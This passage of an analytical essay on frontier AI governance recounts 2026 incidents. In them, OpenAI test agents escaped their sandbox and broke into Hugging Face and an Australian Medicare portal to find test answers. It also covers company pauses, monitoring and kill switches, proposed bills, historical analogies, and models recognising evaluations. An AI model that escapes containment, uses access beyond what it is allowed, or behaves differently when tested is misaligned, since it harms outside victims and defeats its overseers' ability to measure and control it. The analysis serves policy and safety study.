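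However, the department would have to approve a mission unless it found one of four specified reasons to refuse. An agency that wanted to block a mission or attach a condition would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling", and that the government could not deal with it in a less restrictive way. The agency might well have the evidence for a faulty engine or a collision in orbit, but it almost certainly would not for a Martian microbe that may not exist. It would then be in the position of the *Challenger* engineers, who had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Lawmakers who want to license AI models also have to decide who must prove what.

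## Containment failures and pauses at AI companies in 2026

An official must approve the launch of any US spacecraft that carries plutonium, but the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have mostly judged the risks themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that these companies "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Two months earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into another company's computers.

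### How models under test broke into Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task by themselves, in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work, so it was relying heavily on the isolated environment to contain them.

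On 8 July agents reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into part of its systems. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, but the agents went looking for the answers, much like Norbert Wiener's hypothetical machine that wins a war game on points and ruins its country.

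Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion and that the company stopped it and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
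|---|---|
| Late May | Agents gained unauthorised internet access, and an OpenAI team noticed some of it |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to unexpected activity in a cyber test, which they allowed to continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
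| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part |

OpenAI had therefore seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in, and has accepted that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The responders in June had a harder job than the table suggests, because agents in a cyber test are supposed to be attacking something, which makes a real attack hard to spot. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, since by then staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents found another within about a day.

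The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company turned instead to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

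OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is plausible, but the company based this view on its own tests of those safeguards after the breach. It also provides only limited reassurance, because developers will still want to test models with safeguards off to find out what they can do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as intended) as of security.

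Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's 37-page report on 26 August. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. The public therefore has an outside account of the break-in but depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the warnings in May and June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

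### The Australian health portal

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

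OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of noticing the problem, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion. Australia waited about three months after the breach to be told, and a victim that has not noticed an intrusion needs the warning more. Lehane wrote in September that the law should require developers to give prompt written notice when their models get past another organisation's security and reach protected systems or information. Such a duty would remove a company's choice about whether to tell the victim, but it would not help until the company noticed the breach.

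### The August pause

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let work resume gradually. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that time, while smaller training runs and product work continued.

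The breach was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the July incident, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this but could not rule it out, and treated that doubt as a reason for stricter controls.

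OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, even one the company does not plan to release. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

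OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, much of which dated from 2023, and changed how staff respond to alarms. On 27 June the test had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Now, if monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The rule depends on extensive monitoring, which OpenAI estimated would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. A company with a fixed amount of computing could then do only about five-sixths as much work with these models. That is a substantial loss for a company competing to release the best model, and unlike a two-week pause, it recurs with every run.

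### The second pause and the published incidents

On 20 September, an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of barriers.

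In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice that agents were on the internet. This time it took 15 minutes, which is good evidence that monitoring had improved, although the comparison leaves out any escapes that monitoring missed. The human response was less impressive. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the work after 30 minutes unless they had shown that the alarm was false. Containment had also failed again, only a month after OpenAI announced that it had been strengthened.

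During this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

For example, a developer might claim that a model can't do serious harm during training. It could support the claim with evidence that the model can't get past the barriers, that monitoring would catch an attempt, and that staff would stop the run in time. The events of September would have counted against the evidence on barriers and in favour of the evidence on monitoring. A reviewer could then ask whether two and a half hours was fast enough, a much more precise question than whether the model is safe.

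OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Evidence about one model may therefore not apply to a more capable successor. Safety cases are also of little use unless somebody is willing to reject weak ones, and OpenAI makes that decision itself.

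By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the internal safety group decides. The company has said it also looks for incidents itself.

This is far more than the public learned about the Apollo laboratory in 1969, but like the RISKS Forum's collection, it gives no failure rate. The concentration in May and June could mean that later safeguards worked, or that staff had not finished reviewing the later months.

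### The November measures

Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. Some training tasks had previously allowed limited access. A complete ban is easier to enforce because any connection is a sign that something has gone wrong, but it also prevents models from practising on the live internet, which many will use after release.

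OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system does not rely on researchers to write a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops, so a fault should interrupt research rather than leave the models running with no way to stop them.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. If most of the delay on 20 September came from making that decision, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI has removed the decision in one kind of case: its systems now stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Control Room also works only on OpenAI's own systems. If an agent had left ordinary software running on someone else's computer, cutting off the model would not remove that software. Robert Morris faced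 the same difficulty with his worm in 1988.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought these measures together and divided a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to wider use. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It uses its strongest models to search for ways to escape containment. This should reveal many weaknesses, but the next model may be able to find others.

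The second stage begins when employees use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and tests the model's alignment before this stage. The third stage is public release, when many more people can use the model and some will try to misuse it. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before release.

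The research stage gets the strictest containment partly because the experiments can be much larger than anything the public uses. OpenAI, for example, set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Nobody can read every action of 10,000 agents, so people mostly see what the automatic monitors pass on.

### Whether to slow down

The two leading companies at first disagreed about whether the risks justified slowing down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough to carry on, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. In September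 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability. Anthropic's August and September positions don't necessarily conflict, because a company can trust its own safeguards and still want the whole field to move more slowly.

Anthropic dropped its commitment on the grounds that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the less careful ones may take the lead. This is also the main objection to slowing down. The risk depends on the length of the pause. A company with a three-month lead would lose about 15% of it in a two-week pause and all of it in a three-month one. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and covered only part of its work, so they are weak evidence about what a long pause would do.

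Another objection is that a pause by the leading companies could give defenders less time to use the best models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good ones. OpenAI expects models developed elsewhere, including ones that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. But the objection is mainly a reason to let defenders use existing models, which a company can do while it delays training the next one.

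Companies may also want to continue because each generation of models can help researchers make the next one safer. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first. A general pause could also exempt safety work, but such work often makes models more useful too, so someone would have to decide what qualified.

Money also affects these judgements. Axios reported in August that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause could delay products that investors were counting on, and another breach could damage a company's reputation just before the sale.

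The objection about less careful rivals is much weaker if everyone slows down together. After the July breach, several leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building the tools for companies as well as countries to coordinate. In September, OpenAI asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. None of this yet gives a company a way to check that its rivals have slowed down.

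### Three proposals before Congress

By early December members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier models, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on whether a developer would need permission before releasing a model:

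| Proposal | Approval before release | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Representative Lori Trahan) | Not required, but the government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Required for advanced models | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | No general licence, but models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

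The developer bears the burden of proof under a licensing system like MONITOR's, whereas officials bear it if the government only has the power to block.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan first introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Policy Gradients notes that it would also have overridden new state laws on those subjects. The revised bill drops the provision on state laws, and Obernolte is not yet listed as a sponsor.

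Requiring approval before release would not alone have prevented the July breach, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators also test models before companies use them internally, though the prototype may not have reached even that stage. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim for its losses and OpenAI a stronger financial reason to stop the test in June.

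The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. A government testing centre could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The growth limits would apply to every American developer but not to foreign ones, so they only partly answer the objection about less careful rivals.

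The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. By comparison, OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it 16 months later. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is much faster than any of the bills, though auditors hired by a company are less independent of it than government evaluators would be.

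## How analysts apply these precedents to AI, and where the comparisons fail

By 2026, when lawmakers and companies were arguing about whether to pause or license frontier models, AI researchers had been looking for precedents for nearly twenty years. They looked to nuclear weapons and genetics more often than to lunar microbes or the Space Shuttle.

### From Asilomar to the first case studies

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US society of AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The choice of venue recalled a 1975 meeting there, at which biologists agreed on safety rules that restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The AI researchers adopted no such restrictions.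 The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, but it wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, where speakers discussed applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. None of the speakers argued that people should ignore the risks, but sessions on this subject were unlikely to attract people who held that view.

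In 2015 Katja Grace, who ran the research project AI Impacts, published two case studies on whether people can usefully prepare for a new technological danger. One covered the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and the other covered the physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, four years before anyone discovered fission, and arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret. A single good case would show that early preparation is possible, though not that it usually works. Szilard's later efforts were less successful. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians of science Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how he urged physicists in 1939 to stop publishing on fission. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation that fission mattered, and pressed their government harder to act.

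### How improbable a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to an editorial in which *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Price had been academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, so he had a stake in the subject.

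His principle follows from expected harm. Suppose people agree to ignore any risk with an expected harm below a thousandth of a death. They could then ignore a danger that would kill a crew of seven if its probability was below 1 in 7,000, but they could ignore one that would kill all 8 billion people only if its probability was below 1 in 8 trillion.

Price suggested commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight. He called this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that might wipe out humanity. Even at that level, the expected harm is 800 deaths. But nobody could justify a much lower figure, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning would far exceed it. The principle is therefore more useful for deciding which risks to investigate than for setting a limit that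 a developer must meet.

Price compared AI with the *Challenger* launch and acknowledged several differences. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues were experts on the part that failed, whereas nobody had yet built the kind of AI that people worried about most. NASA also had officials whose job was to assess the engineers' warning, even though they did it badly. No institution had that job for AI in 2023, so Price thought scientists and journals had to share the responsibility in the meantime.

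One objection is that engineers can measure the risk of a rocket, while any probability for an AI disaster is an opinion. Price replied that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people often have to use experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price accepted this as a reasonable point about tiny probabilities but said the probabilities experts gave for an AI disaster were far from tiny. This reply depends on which experts people trust, and he acknowledged that major figures were on both sides.

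In defending the principle, Price also says much more about the cost of ignoring a real danger from AI than about the cost of a false alarm. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each sets the burden of proof by weighing the costs of both kinds of error. Price's low bar is easy to accept if a false alarm leads only to more testing, but people should want stronger evidence before a long pause that delays new medicines or helps a careless rival.

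### Which technology AI most resembles

When deciding how to address the risks of AI, many people begin by asking which earlier technology it resembles. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, compared four such technologies. He chose them mainly because influential people already wanted to copy the way governments had handled them. The table shows the features he thought most important.

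| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that people can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, might suit AI if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If the risks are minimal, companies and engineers could set standards by consensus, as they did for the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. He warns against copying the US controls on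 exporting encryption, which set national security against economic interests and failed to stop the software from spreading.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging because the weapons spread less than people expected in the 1960s. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Vermeer observes that efforts to stop the spread focused on things inspectors could find, such as weapons material, test explosions and missiles.

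A frontier model can move between columns of Vermeer's table. While a company is training it on many specialised chips, it resembles nuclear technology, because the work is expensive and governments can track the chips. The finished model is a set of files. If the company publishes them or a thief copies them, the model becomes more like encryption, and controls on chips do much less to contain it. A government might therefore need nuclear-style rules for training and different rules for models that anyone can download.

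Vermeer also doubted that a moratorium on AI research could work without agreement on the risks. In 1974 biologists everywhere observed a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite national rules and public warnings, and other researchers who knew of his plans had not stopped him. By then far more people worked in the field, more money was involved, and the dispute was about ethics as well as laboratory safety. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but Vermeer said even many of its signatories ignored it. He thought a frightening incident might change this. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents, which gives his view some support, but they were short and involved only one company.

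### The trouble with nuclear analogies

Comparisons with nuclear weapons have become especially common. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to win the race for advanced AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Gibbons argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy.

One comparison Gibbons examines is about who makes the decisions. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the comparison usefully shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when people use it for crimes such as cyberattacks. She quotes two other experts who found nothing in nuclear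 history like the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. She concludes that the US government needs more time to deal with the dangers, whereas people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually want to move faster.

Her point about release is sound, but it does not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A nuclear plant accident is a better comparison for that kind of failure than a nuclear launch.

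LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating an international body like the nuclear inspectorate, which some advocates want to do first. They say the same was true of nuclear weapons. International inspectors could do little in a country whose government did not know what its companies were building. But national rules do not restrain foreign developers, so national and international efforts may have to overlap.

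### Why experts should not police themselves

Vermeer treats the Asilomar meeting of 1975 as a success. The roughly 140 participants, including five Soviet scientists, agreed that research could resume under specific restrictions, which US guidelines then reflected. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the biologists' own rules as a small part of a much larger process. On the evening in June 1976 when federal officials announced their guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, while the city council threatened a complete ban if the board could not produce acceptable rules. The board's proposals added regular laboratory inspections and a permanent local committee to the federal requirements. The council adopted them unanimously in February 1977.

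Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This is good evidence that strict outside control doesn't have to ruin a field, but weak evidence that the control helped, since a city with Harvard and MIT might have attracted the industry anyway. Cambridge could inspect laboratories because it knew where they were. An AI company can train a model in one state, test it in another and sell it worldwide, so no city could supervise it in the same way.

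Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of the lie detector shows what can happen when outsiders control only one use of a technology. After a 1922 murder trial, US courts mostly refused to admit its results as evidence. But by 1983 people outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring decisions alone, although there was little scientific evidence that the machines worked. A law that covered only the public release of AI models would similarly miss research prototypes like the one behind the July breach. The historians also recommend recurring reviews, since both a technology and its uses can change after the first approval.

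Outside control can fail too. After 1946 the US government made whole categories of nuclear research secret by default. It used that secrecy to silence critics, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser, and still failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Outside experts can also have conflicts of interest. *Strange Stability* (2026), J. Nathan Matias's essay on a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson, describes Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned for arms control while working privately for weapons-makers. The outside auditors that AI companies are now hiring could face a similar conflict if they depend on those companies for future work.

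### Aviation and nuclear power as models

In October 2026 David Robinson announced in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of the inevitable failures were growing. He thought the leading companies should work more like the aviation and nuclear industries, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

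The July breach supports his general point, because OpenAI was relying mainly on one barrier. But extra layers help much less if the same fault can defeat all of them, as happened with the backup computer on Ariane 5.

Aviation also became safe partly by trial and error. Investigators studied thousands of crashes, and regulators changed the rules after many of them. Each crash killed a few hundred people at most, and the industry survived, so engineers and regulators could learn from it. AI developers can adopt aviation's inspections and backup systems immediately, but they lack the decades of experience that taught engineers which ones they needed. After the worst possible AI failures, society might not get another chance to learn.

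### Four ways a careful organization can drift

Robinson presents aviation and nuclear power as good examples, but Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take two of their three main warnings from the same industries. Their September paper applies Diane Vaughan's theory of *Challenger* to AI companies. It adds the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. The paper identifies four mechanisms:

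- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove that it is dangerous to go ahead. Boeing modified an old design because that was faster and cheaper than building a new aircraft to compete with Airbus.
- **False assurance from prior success.** People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. AI companies may do this when a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm after release.
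- **Structural secrecy.** The way an organization divides its work keeps information from the people who need it. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small problems informally, so nobody analysed them properly. An AI company's safety researchers may likewise fail to reach those who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and the agency's managers overruled some of its engineers. AI companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies.

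Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because all four mechanisms operate at once in young organizations that build systems nobody fully understands. A company could complete every required safety process and still be drifting towards a disaster. The remedies they propose include safety staff who can stop a release without their managers' consent, outside investigators who publish their findings, and a rule that a model moves to wider use only with positive evidence that it is safe.

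The evidence for oversight is the most convincing, since anyone can see that the companies largely judge themselves. The claim about the burden of proof is less clear. It fits OpenAI's June decision to let a suspicious test continue, but the 30-minute rule the company adopted in August reversed the burden for alarms about a likely breach.

Finding all four mechanisms in an organization may be only weak evidence that it will have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that these cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar behaviour in every industry examined, including aviation, which is very safe. Suppose that 5% of all organizations have a disaster, and that the four mechanisms appear in 95% of those organizations and in 60% of the rest. Finding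 the mechanisms in an organization would then raise its estimated risk only from 5% to about 8%.

### What the authors concede, and the test they propose

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have rewritten their policies, but both could also happen in an organization learning under difficult conditions. The full record of normalization becomes available only after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI companies know much more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but argue that awareness is not enough. They also say they partly conflate companies with governments, which face different pressures.

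The comparison is also limited because engineers could measure how deeply gas had burned an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. The authors think this makes the danger worse, because people cannot correct problems they don't notice. It also makes their theory harder to check, since a critic and a company could look at the same behaviour and disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

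They propose a partial test in which researchers would record whether each revision of a company's safety policy made the rules stricter or looser, then compare the revision dates with those of safety findings and competitive events, such as a rival's new model. A company that is learning should change its rules after new safety information, while one that is drifting should loosen them over time in step with competition and further entrench clauses that let it respond to rivals.

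In 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause training, which looks like drift. But the same year, OpenAI began to rewrite its framework after a breach, which looks like learning.

The revisions are also too few to support firm conclusions. If each revision is equally likely to be stricter or looser, all three of a company's revisions will be looser 1 time in 8. Among eight companies with three revisions each, the chance that at least one shows this pattern by luck is about 66%.

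The test can also miss drift if it is applied only to official ratings. Marshall gave the shuttle's booster joint a stricter rating in 1982 after new tests, which would count as learning. But NASA soon waived the backup that the rating required, so someone who read only the ratings would have missed the drift. Researchers who study AI companies would likewise need to see the exceptions that companies make to their rules, and companies seldom publish them.

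### Comparing the cases feature by feature

Analysts often ask whether AI is like an earlier technology as a whole. It is more useful to compare the features that determined how well a safeguard worked:

| Feature | Lunar microbes | Space Shuttle | Plutonium launches | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards against the hazard | NASA, with outside advisers | NASA and its contractors | The agency flying the mission, outside reviewers and sometimes the White House | Mostly the developer, partly using other AI models |
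| Who bears the cost of delay | NASA, which had a deadline | NASA and its contractors | The agency and its scientists | The developer, and people who would benefit from the model |
| How many developers there are | Two governments | One agency | A few governments | A handful at the frontier, and many behind them |
| Whether one examination can settle the question | Nearly, for similar sites | No, because any flight could fail | Partly, because many missions can use one tested design | No, because each new model needs new tests |
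| Whether people can measure and repair failures | Hardly, and an escape might be permanent | Yes, using recovered parts | Mostly, by testing casings on the ground | Partly, but they cannot recall copies |
| Whether the hazard can respond to a test | No | No | No | Yes |

In all four cases, the organization that wants to go ahead also does much of the work of guarding against the risks. Degroot's findings about the leaky Apollo quarantine are therefore relevant to AI, even though microbes and AI models are otherwise very different. But AI companies also use AI models to monitor other AI models, because there is too much activity for people to read. This could allow much closer supervision than NASA's inspectors managed. It also introduces a new weakness, because a monitor trained in a similar way to the model it watches may make the same mistakes.

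The cost of delay is a greater obstacle for AI than it was for most of NASA's projects. Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm to society. If the company would bear only $500 million of that harm, it loses money by waiting, although society gains $9 billion. Making developers liable for harm would bring their interests closer to the public's. The calculation changes if the delay also deprives people of something valuable, such as a new medicine. A late probe to Saturn mostly disappointed scientists, so analysts can learn little from the plutonium launches about how to weigh such losses.

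The number of developers matters because one careless project may be enough to cause a disaster. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance that at least one has an accident is about 4% with two developers, 10% with five and 33% with twenty. To keep the total at 2% with twenty developers, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.1%. The same arithmetic applied when COSPAR divided an allowance for contaminating Mars, but only two countries could then reach the planet. AI has more developers, and anyone who runs a downloaded model without its safeguards adds another source of risk. In this respect AI is closer to the early Internet, where a single student could disrupt thousands of computers.

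The Apollo committee could recommend ending the quarantine after a few missions because lunar rock does not change from one sample to the next. An AI company changes its models every few months, and even the same model may become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools. Results for an old model are still useful, but they don't establish whether the next one is safe. However, a company can run a model through millions of simulated tasks in a short time, whereas NASA flew the shuttle only 135 times in 30 years. Even that many tests can miss the rarest failures and those that occur in situations unlike the tests.

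Barkett's group is only partly right that AI failures are hard to measure. After the July break-in, investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done day by day from recorded events, a kind of record that *Challenger*'s engineers lacked. But such a record often doesn't explain why a model acted as it did. Engineers could redesign a faulty joint and understand how the change would help. Developers usually correct a model by training it further, and then have to check whether they have removed the problem or only made it less visible. A company can replace a model on its own servers within hours, much faster than software vendors could distribute repairs in 1988, but it cannot replace copies that other people have downloaded.

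The clearest difference from the spaceflight cases, shown in the last row of the table, is that an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Neither a lunar microbe in a culture dish nor an O-ring could detect a test and behave differently because of it. Robinson warned that AI models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only about 1 test in 2,500, and evaluators will underestimate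 its rate of misbehavior by a factor of 25, however many tests of the same kind they run.

Closer precedents exist outside spaceflight. Some computer viruses change their form to avoid detection, and critics of missile defence worried about an enemy who would adapt to whatever the designers had tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an even better match, because their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor models in real use or make tests harder to recognise. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, so investigators could look for it there. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and if developers have to observe it in real use, they may discover the problem only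 after it has done harm.
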